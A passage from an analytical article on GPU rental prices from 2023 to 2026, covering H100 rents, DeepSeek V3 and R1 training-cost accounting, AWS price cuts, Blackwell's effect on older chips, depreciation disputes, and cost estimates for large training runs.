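| Starting price | Total rent over five years | Cheah's result |
|---|---|---|
| $4.50 | $147,800 | Return of more than 20% a year |
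| $2.85 | $93,600 | Return barely above 10% a year |
| $1.65 | $54,200 | Loss at any lower price |

The break-even price of $1.65 is easy to confirm, because rent at that price almost exactly covers the $50,000 and five years of electricity at 10 cents an hour. The returns of 12% a year at $2.85 and 23% at $4.50 are more doubtful. They match what an investor would earn if all the money arrived at the end of the fifth year, but the owner collects rent throughout, and the highest payments come first. Calculated year by year, the return at $2.85 is about 26%.

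However, Cheah overstates the return by assuming full occupancy, which he himself calls unreasonable, and by omitting most running costs. Patel and Nishball's earlier estimate for hosting was about $2,800 per GPU per year. Using that figure instead of the cost of electricity alone reduces the return at $2.85 to 20% for a full cluster, and to 10% for one that is empty about a sixth of the time. Cheah's threshold of $2.85 is therefore a fair guide for an ordinary operator, although his stated assumptions don't lead to it.

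Hosting raises the break-even price from $1.65 to about $1.95. Cheaper hardware lowers it again, and $50,000 per GPU looks high for late 2024. Patel and Nishball priced a sensibly equipped H100 server at $256,400, or about $32,000 per GPU, excluding the network that connects it to other servers. In December Bit Digital ordered 1,040 H200s in complete servers for about $30 million, or $28,800 per GPU. If networking and installation brought the total to $40,000 per GPU, the break-even price with hosting would be $1.64.

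On Hacker News, a man building a rival service with AMD chips insisted that nobody could make money renting out H100s at $2. Another user thought $2 was still profitable for an operator with cheap power and buildings. Their disagreement depends mostly on how long a chip can be rented out. One participant spread a price of $25,000 over three years, which comes to almost $1 an hour before any other cost. The editor of Cheah's article replied that GPUs stay useful for five to seven years, which would roughly halve that amount.

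Patel and Nishball's 2023 cost estimate of $1.525 an hour included borrowing at 13% interest, so an operator with similar costs and a fully rented cluster could have made a profit at $2, but one with expensive hardware or many idle machines would have lost money. Cheah thought that a new cloud risked losing money if it charged less than $2.25 and would struggle to find enough customers at $3 or more.

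Low rents mainly discouraged people from buying more chips. Existing chips stayed on the market because an owner still does better by renting them out as long as the rent covers the electricity. Prices could therefore stay below the full cost of a new H100 for a long time.

### The price of a large cluster

Cheah predicted that big H100 clusters would keep a premium, at $2.90 an hour or more, because developers who needed one had no alternative. Voltage Park already charged more for GPUs connected by InfiniBand, a fast network for training, than for those on ordinary Ethernet. One Hacker News user asked why nobody bought up cheap single H100s and combined them into a cluster. Another answered that this would work only if InfiniBand already connected them.

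Lambda's $4.49 price supports Cheah's prediction for customers who wanted a networked cluster without a long commitment, but Bit Digital's contracts are evidence against it for customers who could sign for years. Bit Digital's customer paid about $2.79 per GPU-hour for 2,048 chips in January, when Cheah's general market price was $2.85, and agreed to a lower rate in June. Bit Digital apparently valued a three-year commitment enough to give up any premium for size.

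The difference mattered to anyone hoping to train a large model at 2024's lowest prices. A GPT-4-size run would take more than three years on a resold block of 512 H100s. The same run would take about 150 days on the 4,096 chips in Bit Digital's June contract and use about $38 million of GPU time, but the customer had to commit to $275 million.

Contract prices reached $2 at the end of the year. In December, Bit Digital signed a two-year, $20.2 million deal to supply 576 GPUs to an investment fund that rents out computing time. That works out to $2.00 per GPU-hour, 28% less than Bit Digital's customer had paid in January, even though the new chips were H200s, a later Hopper model with more memory than the H100.

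## December 2024 to September 2025: DeepSeek's published training bills

In December 2024, the month of Bit Digital's $2 contract, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released an open-weight model called V3. It also published the number of GPU-hours that training had taken, which few leading developers do. The total was 2,788,000 hours, at an estimated cost of $5,576,000, which Willison considered by far the most interesting detail of the release. DeepSeek based the estimate on an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

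The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. An H800 does the arithmetic used in training as fast as an H100, but its links to other chips in the same machine run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, as Zhao, Deng and colleagues explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's follow-up paper on its hardware.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
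|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, which for V3 was 14.8 trillion tokens. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions. DeepSeek said the total covered only the official training run, not its earlier research and experiments.

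### Checking the hours

Many people suspected that DeepSeek had used more computing than it reported. Outsiders can check this, because training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token. Over 14.8 trillion training tokens, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of a GPT-4-size run. Zhao and colleagues give a slightly higher 250 billion operations per token, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

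At 40% utilization, the lower total would take 2.3 million H100 hours. DeepSeek reported 15% more than that for pre-training, so its figure is plausible. Epoch AI did a similar calculation in early 2025 and found no sign of underreporting. Its analyst instead wondered why the run had cost so much, since he estimated that it used only about 23% of the chip's peak 8-bit speed. He had assumed a slower plug-in version of the H800, but Zhao and colleagues say they used the main server version, which lowers the estimate to about 17%.

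*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that V3 would need 2.5 million GPU-hours, also close to the reported number. But its predicted cost was $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, mainly because it priced a GPU-hour at about $1.16.

### A GPT-4-level model from a much smaller run

By the end of 2024, a developer could match GPT-4's abilities with a training run that used fewer operations. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) includes DeepSeek's own tests of V3 against GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4. V3 scored higher on a broad test of knowledge (88.5 to 87.2), graduate-level science questions (59.1 to 49.9) and real software problems (42.0 to 38.8), but much lower on short factual questions (24.9 to 38.2).

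V3 needed so little arithmetic largely because it is a mixture of experts. In a dense model, every parameter is used for every token. Most of V3's layers instead contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. The model can store what it learns in 671 billion parameters, but the cost of training depends mostly on the 37 billion used for each token.

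Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B took nearly ten times as many operations per token as V3, according to Zhao and colleagues. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, and Willison gives its total as 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times V3's. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $62 million.

Many analysts believe that GPT-4 was also a mixture of experts. If so, V3's advantage over it must come partly from newer methods and better data. Epoch AI points out that the dense Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train as V3 and still scored well below it, and attributes the difference to progress in algorithms.

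*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year. Over the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4 and V3, that would be an 11-fold reduction. V3 used about a sixth as much computing as GPT-4 and was a better model, so it was roughly in line with the trend.

A mixture of experts is harder to train efficiently because a token's experts usually sit on different chips. Epoch AI calculated that sending the tokens to their experts could alone have taken 11 days if all the data had traveled over the network between machines. The return trips and the second half of each training step, in which the model corrects its errors, could have brought the total above the 55 days that pre-training took. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts in at most four machines and sent data while the chips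 were calculating. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes such training as "fundamentally communication-bound" unless developers design for the problem. A newcomer who wants to copy V3's savings still needs a fast network between chips.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process and take up half the memory of 16-bit ones. Rounding errors can build up and damage the model, but in trials on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. Patel and colleagues say that leading American labs had been training this way for some time.

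For V3, the faster arithmetic did little more than offset the communication delays. Each GPU-hour of pre-training delivered about 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP, slightly less than a 16-bit run at 40% utilization would deliver. That is an ordinary amount of work per hour, and the bill was small because the run needed few operations.

### A price that nobody paid

DeepSeek trained V3 "on our own cluster with 2048 H800 GPUs", not on rented chips, according to a company statement quoted in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. The $2 is an accounting price that converts GPU hours into dollars so that readers can compare training runs.

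*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also estimates what several other teams spent on training by multiplying their GPU-hours by a rental price, in this case RunPod's on-demand prices on April 28, 2026. At the $2.49 an hour RunPod charged for an ordinary H100, V3's training would have cost $6.9 million.

DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour was reasonable for December 2024, when Bit Digital's customer agreed to pay that much for H200s. But a company with only $5.6 million could not have done what DeepSeek did. The V3 run used 2,048 GPUs for just 57 days, but buying that many at the 2024 US server price of about $32,000 per GPU would cost $66 million. Renting them for a year at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $36 million.

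Because the GPU-hours are public, anyone can recalculate the bill at other prices. The table gives the cost of V3 and of a GPT-4-size run on H100s at 40% utilization, using four rental prices: the 2023 peak, the middle of the one-year contract range in late 2023, the price DeepSeek assumed, and the contract price of October 2025.

| Price per GPU-hour | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4-size run |
|---|---|---|
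| $8.00 | $22.3 million | $118 million |
| $2.98 | $8.3 million | $44 million |
| $2.00 | $5.6 million | $29 million |
| $1.70 | $4.7 million | $25 million |

V3 would have cost less at the highest GPU rental price of 2023 than a GPT-4-size run at the lowest price of 2025. V3 takes 81% fewer GPU-hours than the larger run. The fall in rental prices cuts the cost by about as much if the comparison starts from $8 per GPU-hour. It saves only about half as much if the comparison starts from the typical contract price of late 2023, in which case efficiency accounts for most of the saving.

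### The market reaction and the $1.6 billion estimate

V3's bill had been public for about a month before it alarmed investors. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason step by step, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 16.86% in one day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). No company had ever lost so much market value in a day. Nusca (2025) reported double-digit falls at other chipmakers. Investors worried that if good models were this cheap to train, AI companies would not need all the chips they planned to buy.

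Patel and colleagues thought this was backwards. At the end of January they reported that demand for DeepSeek's models was already pushing up rental prices for H100s and H200s. That increase can't have lasted, since one-year H100 contracts cost less than $2 by October.

The analysts also called the "$6M" headline wrong because it treated one item of spending as the whole cost of the model. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created and financed it, and the two used them for trading, serving customers, research and training. The analysts put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and of running them at $944 million.

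The server estimate comes to $32,000 per chip, in line with prices at the time, so its accuracy depends mainly on the number of chips, which is hard to verify from outside. Zhao and colleagues say that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept DeepSeek's training network to just over 2,000 GPUs, although its design could have connected 16,384. But they are describing a single cluster, and the company may well have had many more chips elsewhere.

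The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The $1.6 billion is the estimated purchase price of all the servers that two companies used for several kinds of work. The $5.576 million is what it would cost to rent about 4% of the chips in those servers for two months. It excludes, among other things, the months of staff and GPU time that Patel and colleagues say DeepSeek spent developing a more memory-efficient way for the model to relate each token to earlier ones.

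A fairer comparison is with other companies' final runs. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a competitor of V3, in the tens of millions of dollars.

### What the $294,000 for R1 covers

DeepSeek didn't say at first what R1 had cost. Patel and colleagues suspected that it was hiding the number because the real one would reveal more GPUs than the company wanted to admit. The answer came in September 2025, when the journal Nature published the R1 paper with a cost table in its supplement. DeepSeek again assumed $2 an hour:

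| Step | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero was an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards correct answers. DeepSeek then used its output to help produce training examples for R1. It trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 hours, each on 512 H800s, which matches the totals in the table.

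CTV News reported that R1 "cost US$294,000 to train", but this covers only the training DeepSeek did after starting from V3's pre-trained parameters. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the base model cost roughly $6 million more. Together, the two published costs come to $5.87 million. They exclude preparatory experiments, including some that DeepSeek ran on A100s with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model.

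For a newcomer, though, $294,000 can be the more relevant figure, because anyone can download V3's parameters, the same starting point DeepSeek used, and avoid paying for pre-training.

Epoch AI had guessed in early 2025 that R1 cost about $1 million on top of V3, more than three times the published figure. Based on DeepSeek's earlier work, its analyst assumed that the model generated 65,536 answers in each training step, and he warned that this assumption was his biggest source of uncertainty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives only 512 for a 32-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way. If R1-Zero used batches of about that size, its training took far less arithmetic than Epoch AI thought, but the chips did that arithmetic much more slowly. Generating answers one token at a time uses a chip's arithmetic units poorly, so the standard cost formula is less reliable for this kind of training.

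### A rented run in 2026

The American startup Arcee AI published a broader cost figure in 2026. Interconnects covered the release of its Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of which are active for each token. Arcee said it had spent a total of $20 million on four models over six months, including computing, salaries, data and storage.

Trinity Large was the biggest of the four. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, the company trained it on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 Blackwell-generation B300 chips, working with an outside computing provider, Prime Intellect. The preview version scored 87.2 on the broad knowledge test on which V3 scored 88.5. Arcee's technology chief, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that pre-training took 33 days and would probably have taken two to three months on Hopper chips.

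That works out to 1.62 million GPU-hours and about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 40% of the arithmetic in V3's pre-training. If all $20 million had gone on those hours, each would have cost more than $12, about six times what DeepSeek assumed for an H800. Much of the money must therefore have paid for staff, data and the other models. Arcee's total is closer than DeepSeek's to what a new developer needs to raise, although it doesn't show how much of it was rent.

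## 2025: Blackwell, cloud price cuts and the October low

By the autumn of 2025, the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek had assumed was more than most customers paid for an H100 on a one-year contract. SemiAnalysis gives the following price ranges, along with its composite index:

| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
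| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $2.70–3.00 | $3.60 |
| Second quarter | $1.80–2.10 | $2.50–3.00 | $3.34 |
| July | $1.70–2.00 | $2.25–3.00 | $2.79 |
| August and September | $1.50–2.00 | $2.00–3.00 | $2.90 |
| October | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| December | $1.45–2.00 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.81 |

The contract price reached its low in October, when the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range was $1.70. The range covers the middle half of prices from the company's monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers.

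The midpoint fell by 15% between the end of 2024 and October 2025. It had already dropped by a third over the previous year or so, from $2.98 to $2.00. About three-quarters of the fall since late 2023 therefore came before Nvidia's Blackwell chips reached customers in volume.

In 2025 the bottom of the contract price range fell by 24%, while the top fell by 7%. Patel and Nishball assumed in August that an H100 cost providers $1.42 an hour to supply. At that cost, the cheapest quarter of October contracts would have earned providers at most 3 cents of profit per GPU-hour.

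### Amazon's 44% cut

Amazon made the year's biggest change in a posted price. On June 5, AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) announced lower rates for three GPU models, backdated to June 1 for on-demand customers. AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* lists on-demand cuts of 44% for the H100, 33% for the A100 and 25% for the H200. Customers who committed to one or three years of H100 use got cuts of 25% to 45%, depending on the plan.

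Amazon published percentages without dollar amounts, which has caused confusion. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) notes that some price trackers put the new rate at about $3.90 an hour, and Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, lists $3.50. Neither figure matches Amazon's price list. A 44% cut from the $12.29 per GPU-hour that AWS charged in 2023 gives $6.88, which AWS still charged in 2026.

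Amazon said it was passing on savings from its growing scale. But it also said in the same announcement that GPUs were scarce because demand had outgrown supply, and a seller of something scarce doesn't normally need to cut its price by almost half. Uptime Institute's *Cloud AI price cuts challenge dedicated deployments* (2025) suggests other reasons. Customers were moving from Amazon's older machines to its new ones with Blackwell B200 chips, and neoclouds were charging less. Amazon had also become better at sharing GPUs between teams, and with higher sales it could accept a thinner margin on each sale.

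The timing fits the Blackwell explanation, since Amazon had launched its B200 machines on May 15, three weeks before the cut. But Amazon's H200 price suggests a simpler explanation, that the H100 price was left over from the 2023 shortage and overdue for a correction whether or not Blackwell had arrived. Cloudchipr's *p5.48xlarge* lists Amazon's machine with eight H200s at $63.30 an hour, or $7.91 per chip. Before the 25% cut in June, that would have been about $10.55, so Amazon was apparently charging less for an H200 than for the older H100, which has less memory.

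Uptime Institute expected Google and Microsoft to follow, but both kept their list prices. IntuitionLabs found that Microsoft's H100 rates dated from December 2023 and March 2024, and Google still listed $11.06 in September 2025.

On June 17, AWS introduced a one-year savings plan for the H100 and H200 at up to 40% below the on-demand rate (*One Year EC2 Instance Savings Plans are now available*, 2025). Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*, a listing from April 2026, gives the one-year rate as $34.68 an hour for eight H100s, or $4.33 per chip, which is still two and a half times the October contract price. Amazon's cut therefore did little for new customers who were free to sign with a neocloud, and mattered more to companies whose data and software were already at Amazon.

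The price cut also weakened the case for buying GPUs instead of renting them. Uptime Institute estimated that a company had to keep its own GPUs busy at least 33% of the time to beat the average cloud price before the cut, and at least 38% of the time after it.

The composite index fell by 16% from the second quarter to July, while the midpoint for one-year contracts fell by only 5%. Amazon's price cut probably accounts for much of the difference, because the composite gives hyperscalers extra weight.

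### Posted prices at smaller clouds

Smaller sellers also cut prices, from a much lower starting point. According to IntuitionLabs, several reduced H100 rates by 20 to 25% at a time in June and July. Cudo Compute cut its price to $1.80 an hour, and Nebius and Hyperstack cut theirs to between $2.00 and $2.49. Vast.ai offered the main version of the H100 for $1.49 in a July promotion. Lambda charged $2.99 per chip for an eight-chip machine, while CoreWeave, which serves customers who need fast networks, charged $6.16.

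Crosley cites another index, from the data company Silicon Data, that fell 23% in nine months, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. This is roughly in line with SemiAnalysis's on-demand prices. Crosley's claim that more than 300 new providers entered the market in 2025 is harder to believe. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reports that SemiAnalysis's first list of GPU clouds that year had 131 companies, old and new.

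Averages of posted prices can move in the wrong direction. AIMultiple, which tracks such prices, found that even as neocloud prices fell, its H100 median rose from about $2 to about $3 because Google had added a more expensive version of the machine to its listing.

### How a new chip lowers the rent of an old one

A newer chip can make an old one cheaper even if nothing about the old one changes. Suppose a training run takes 1,000 hours on an H100, and a Blackwell chip does *k* times as much work per hour. The same run then takes 1,000 ÷ *k* hours on Blackwell. If a Blackwell chip costs $4 an hour and *k* is 2, the run costs $2,000 on Blackwell, so nobody with a free choice would pay more than $2 an hour for the H100:

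**highest H100 rent = Blackwell rent ÷ k**

The value of *k* depends on the job. *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts the theoretical peak 16-bit speed of the GB200, the fastest of the first Blackwell chips, at 2.5 times that of the H100. The measured speedup was a little lower in the 2025 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark for which companies submit timed training runs. NVIDIA reported that 512 Hopper chips finished a test based on Llama 3.1 405B in 269.12 minutes and 512 GB200s finished it in 121.09, which makes *k* about 2.22.

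In August 2025 the midpoint price for a one-year H100 contract was $1.75 an hour. At the measured speeds, a GB200 was better value than that if it rented for less than $3.89 an hour.

GB200 owners could have afforded to charge much less. Patel and Nishball estimated that a GB200 cost about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100. They priced a full rack of 72 chips, with networking and storage, at about $3.9 million, or $54,000 per chip, compared with $31,000 for an H100. Each GB200 also draws 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for an H100. They estimated that an H100 cost $1.42 an hour to provide, so a GB200 would cost $2.27. At the 23% markup that owners earned by renting out an H100 at $1.75, a GB200 would rent for $2.80. An H100 would then be worth at most $1.26 an hour, 28% less than customers were paying.

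Actual Blackwell rents a few months later departed even further from the rule. In early March 2026, according to Ornn Compute Price Index figures cited by Tunguz, a B200 rented for $2.31 an hour and the older H200 for $2.03. If the B200 also did 2.2 times the work, the H200 should have rented for no more than $1.05. At $2.03, it made sense only for customers who would get less than 14% more work from a B200 or who couldn't get one.

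### Did Blackwell cause the fall?

The rule assumes that customers can get enough of the new chip and that it works, but in 2025 it often didn't work for large training runs. Patel and Nishball reported on August 20 that nobody had yet completed a large run on the GB200's 72-chip racks, not even the most advanced labs and cloud companies. Developers were still using H100s, H200s and Google's own chips for their biggest models.

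The main trouble was the copper wiring that connects the 72 chips in a rack, which remained unreliable even after long testing. Operators also complained that the tools for finding faults were poor. The MLPerf result doesn't reflect these problems because a two-hour run gives hardware little time to fail. A GB200 needs to be at least 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to be worth its extra cost. It measured 2.2 times as fast, so it could lose up to 28% of its working time to breakdowns, compared with an H100, before it stopped being worth the extra cost. Time that engineers spent on repairs would lower that margin.

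Patel and Nishball expected the software to improve considerably by the end of the year. In the benchmark's next round, NVIDIA reported that the GB300, an upgraded version of the GB200, trained the same model 1.9 times as fast as the GB200 had, and up to 4.2 times as fast as Hopper. Some of that gain came from 4-bit arithmetic, which would help only developers who could train at such low precision without harming their models.

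B200s were easier to adopt because they didn't depend on the 72-chip racks. Six months after its March 2025 rating of GPU clouds, SemiAnalysis wrote that B200s had arrived at scale and that hyperscale customers were receiving GB200s. The H100 contract price reached its low in October and barely moved for the rest of the year. If deliveries of the new chips had been driving H100 rents down, the fall should have sped up around the time they arrived.

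In 2026, SemiAnalysis said that demand for H100s had held firm in late 2025, and in many cases strengthened, as more companies adopted open-weight models and needed chips to run them. For some training work, the H100 still offered the best value. It said most people in the industry had expected Hopper rents to drop considerably as Blackwell deployments grew. SemiAnalysis arranges rentals between labs and neoclouds, so it has an interest in an active market, but its price history supports its account.

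H100 rents were stable in late 2025, but they might have risen without Blackwell deliveries. New supply usually lowers the rent of old hardware when customers move to the new machines and give up the old ones. The large labs took new machines but also renewed their H100 and H200 leases, according to SemiAnalysis.

In 2025, the expectation of more Blackwell chips probably affected rental prices more than the chips already delivered. In April 2024, Patel and Nishball had calculated how much faster the new chips would be and predicted that Nvidia would raise prices much less than it had with the H100. H100 owners could therefore expect their rents to fall. Suppose an owner could get $1.75 an hour now but expected only $1.26 a year later. A two-year contract at about $1.50 would bring in the same money without the risk of finding no customer in the second year. If many owners made the same calculation,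 contract prices would fall well before the new chips were in use.

Competition between neoclouds would also have lowered prices even without Blackwell. An owner who holds out for $1.85 an hour, the midpoint in July, and leaves a chip idle for a month earns an average of $1.70 over the year. Accepting $1.70 immediately earns the same, and is better if the wait might be longer. More than 100 rivals were looking for customers, as were companies reselling capacity they had paid for in advance, so a long wait was a real risk.

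The two causes are hard to separate because both lead owners to accept lower prices to fill their machines. The wider contract range suggests competition, since the cheapest sellers cut their prices sharply while others hardly changed theirs. The October prices also hint at the Blackwell effect. The bottom of the on-demand range rose from $2.00 to $2.20 while the contract range fell another 5 cents, which may mean that owners were less worried about current demand than about the year ahead. But on-demand prices change irregularly, and a single month is weak evidence.

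A better test would compare contracts of different lengths. If owners feared Blackwell, they should have discounted two- and three-year contracts much more than short ones, while ordinary competition should have lowered all prices by similar amounts. SemiAnalysis has collected prices for each length since 2023, but only subscribers can see the full set.

Delivered Blackwell chips appear to have contributed least to the fall in GPU rental prices, because most of the fall happened before they arrived and it stopped once they were available in quantity. Competition and fear of Blackwell's arrival better explain the 2025 decline, though nobody outside the market can say how much each contributed.

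### How long does a GPU keep its value?

In late 2025, many investors expected H100 rental prices to keep falling steeply, which led to a dispute over the accounts of the largest technology companies. A company that buys a GPU spreads the expense over the years it expects to use the chip, which accountants call depreciation. A longer assumed life means a smaller expense each year and a higher reported profit.

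The depreciation period can have a large effect on profit. For example, an H100 might cost $31,250, including its share of the server, network and storage, and rent for $1.70 an hour around the clock. Hosting costs about 32 cents an hour by the 2023 estimate. Over a three-year life, depreciation is $1.19 an hour, which leaves a profit of 19 cents before interest. Over six years, depreciation falls to 59 cents an hour and the profit rises to 79 cents.

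In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the US housing collapse, accused hyperscalers of exploiting this. He said they were assuming unrealistically long lives for their chips, which "artificially boosts" their profits, Li reported for CNBC. He noted that Nvidia releases a new generation every two to three years. He estimated that the practice would overstate Oracle's profits by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8% by 2028, according to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*. Meta had lengthened the assumed life of some of its servers and network equipment that January.

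Dubach (2025), in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*, gives a lower figure for Alphabet, whose net profit would fall by roughly 10% if the assumed life were cut from six years to three. Others shared Burry's doubts; SemiAnalysis recalls that financial analysts at the time criticized any cloud company that depreciated its GPUs over six years.

The investment newsletter Altimetry replied that Burry was fundamentally wrong and that old chips still had plenty of useful life. It also noted that he had bet against Nvidia and Palantir, so he would make money if investors lost faith in AI companies.

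Nvidia's release schedule is weak evidence that GPUs have short useful lives, because owners keep renting out an old chip as long as the rent covers its running costs. Amazon gave this view some support in June 2025 when, along with its price cuts, it made A100s available on demand in more regions, including Seoul, Sydney and London. AIMultiple still found listings for GPUs released before 2020, whose median price fell from $1.77 to $1.14 an hour during 2025. But only one or two providers offered each model, and a listing doesn't prove that anyone is renting the chip.

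Burry's charge is stronger if it concerns how fast chips lose value rather than how long they stay in use. One-year contract prices for the H100 fell by 43% in the two years to October 2025. If they had kept falling at that rate, an H100 installed in late 2023 would have rented for about 56 cents an hour at the end of its sixth year. That would still have exceeded the 32 cents an hour for hosting, so the owner would have had good reason to keep it running. But the remaining 24 cents would have covered less than half of the 59 cents an hour in depreciation. A company could therefore have been right about how long it would use its chips and still have reported too much profit in the early years and losses later.

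Burry made his accusation a month after the contract price reached its low. Rental prices then rose in 2026, which strengthened the case for longer useful lives for GPUs.

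## What a GPT-4-size run and a 10^26 FLOP run cost at 2023 and 2025 prices

The GPU time for a GPT-4-size run cost about $25 million at the October 2025 low of $1.70 an hour. It would have cost $118 million at the 2023 peak price. A 10^26 FLOP run needs almost five times as much computing, and its cost fell from $562 million to $119 million over the same period.

Assuming 40% utilization, the GPT-4-size run takes 14.7 million H100-hours and the 10^26 FLOP run takes 70.2 million. The table gives the cost of each run at five GPU rental prices from 2023 to 2025.

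| Price per GPU-hour | What the price was | GPT-4-size run | 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | Peak price for scarce chips, 2023 | $118 million | $562 million |
| $4.70 | Early H100 rentals, 2023 | $69 million | $330 million |
| $2.85 | Several providers, start of 2024 | $42 million | $200 million |
| $2.00 | Two-year contract for H200s, December 2024 | $29 million | $140 million |
| $1.70 | Middle of the one-year contract range, October 2025 | $25 million | $119 million |

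The prices in these rows come from different sources, so they don't form a single price history. The first three come from Cheah, who doesn't give the contract terms. The fourth is from Bit Digital's deal and matches the price DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. The last comes from SemiAnalysis' survey of one-year contracts.

The price of the same service therefore fell by less than the drop from $8 to $1.70 an hour suggests. On one-year contracts, which cost about $2.98 an hour in late 2023, the GPT-4-size run became $19 million cheaper and the 10^26 FLOP run became $90 million cheaper.

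### Checking the formula against Llama 3.1

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the formula because its training run falls between the two runs in size and Meta published both its compute and its GPU-hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's model description, reproduced on Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* page, gives 30.84 million H100-hours.

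At 40% utilization, the formula gives 26.7 million hours. Meta used 16% more, so its chips averaged 34.6% of their peak speed over the whole run.

Interruptions explain part of the gap. Meta's utilization figures of 38% to 43% cover only the time when training was running, and the job stopped 466 times in one 54-day period. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. At 41% utilization for 90% of the time, the formula gives 28.9 million hours, which closes a little over half of the gap.

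Most of the rest probably comes from how Meta counted the arithmetic. The budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP matches the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, applied to about 15.6 trillion tokens. That rule leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the others in the same text. NVIDIA gives 2.17 × 10^16 operations for training the model on one text of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65 trillion per token, which is 9% more than the rule gives.

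If Meta's utilization figures include attention, the run took about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. The formula then gives 31.5 million GPU-hours, 2% above the reported total. An exact match would be a coincidence, because training conditions changed during the run. The GPUs ran at 43% of peak speed in a cluster of 8,192 and at 41% in a cluster of 16,384. Near the end, Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens in progressively longer texts, which need more attention operations per token.

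A first-time renter could reasonably add the same 16% to the estimates in the first table. At $1.70 an hour, that raises the cost of the GPT-4-size run to $29 million and the 10^26 FLOP run to $138 million. The renter may well need a bigger margin, because Meta ran its own cluster with experienced staff.

Estimates based on benchmark results are much lower. Patel and Nishball calculated that pre-training Llama 3 405B on 15 trillion tokens would cost $29.1 million at $1.42 per GPU-hour, their estimate of what an H100 costs its owner. That pays for 20.5 million GPU-hours, a third fewer than Meta reported. They assumed the 54% utilization they had measured on smaller clusters and didn't allow for interruptions. At the same hourly cost, Meta's reported hours would cost $44 million.

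### How much utilization changes the bill

The number of hours is inversely proportional to utilization, so a run at 30% costs two-thirds more than one at 50%.

| Utilization | GPT-4-size run at $8.00 | GPT-4-size run at $1.70 | 10^26 run at $8.00 | 10^26 run at $1.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $157 million | $33 million | $749 million | $159 million |
| 40% | $118 million | $25 million | $562 million | $119 million |
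| 50% | $94 million | $20 million | $449 million | $95 million |

Lower rental prices also reduced the cost of using chips inefficiently. On the 10^26 FLOP run, a drop in utilization from 40% to 30% adds $187 million at $8 an hour but only $40 million at $1.70. A company renting at the lower price has less reason to delay a run for months while its engineers speed up the software.

Small projects report utilization well above and well below this range. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained on filtered data, measured 558 trillion FLOP per second per chip on H100s, or 56% of the peak. It used 128 chips, few enough that communication between machines causes relatively little delay. The paper also cites an estimate that an H100 can reach at most 794.5 trillion FLOP per second in practice on the multiplications that make up most of training. If that is right, even perfect software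 couldn't bring the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run in 16-bit numbers below about $59 million at $1.70 an hour.

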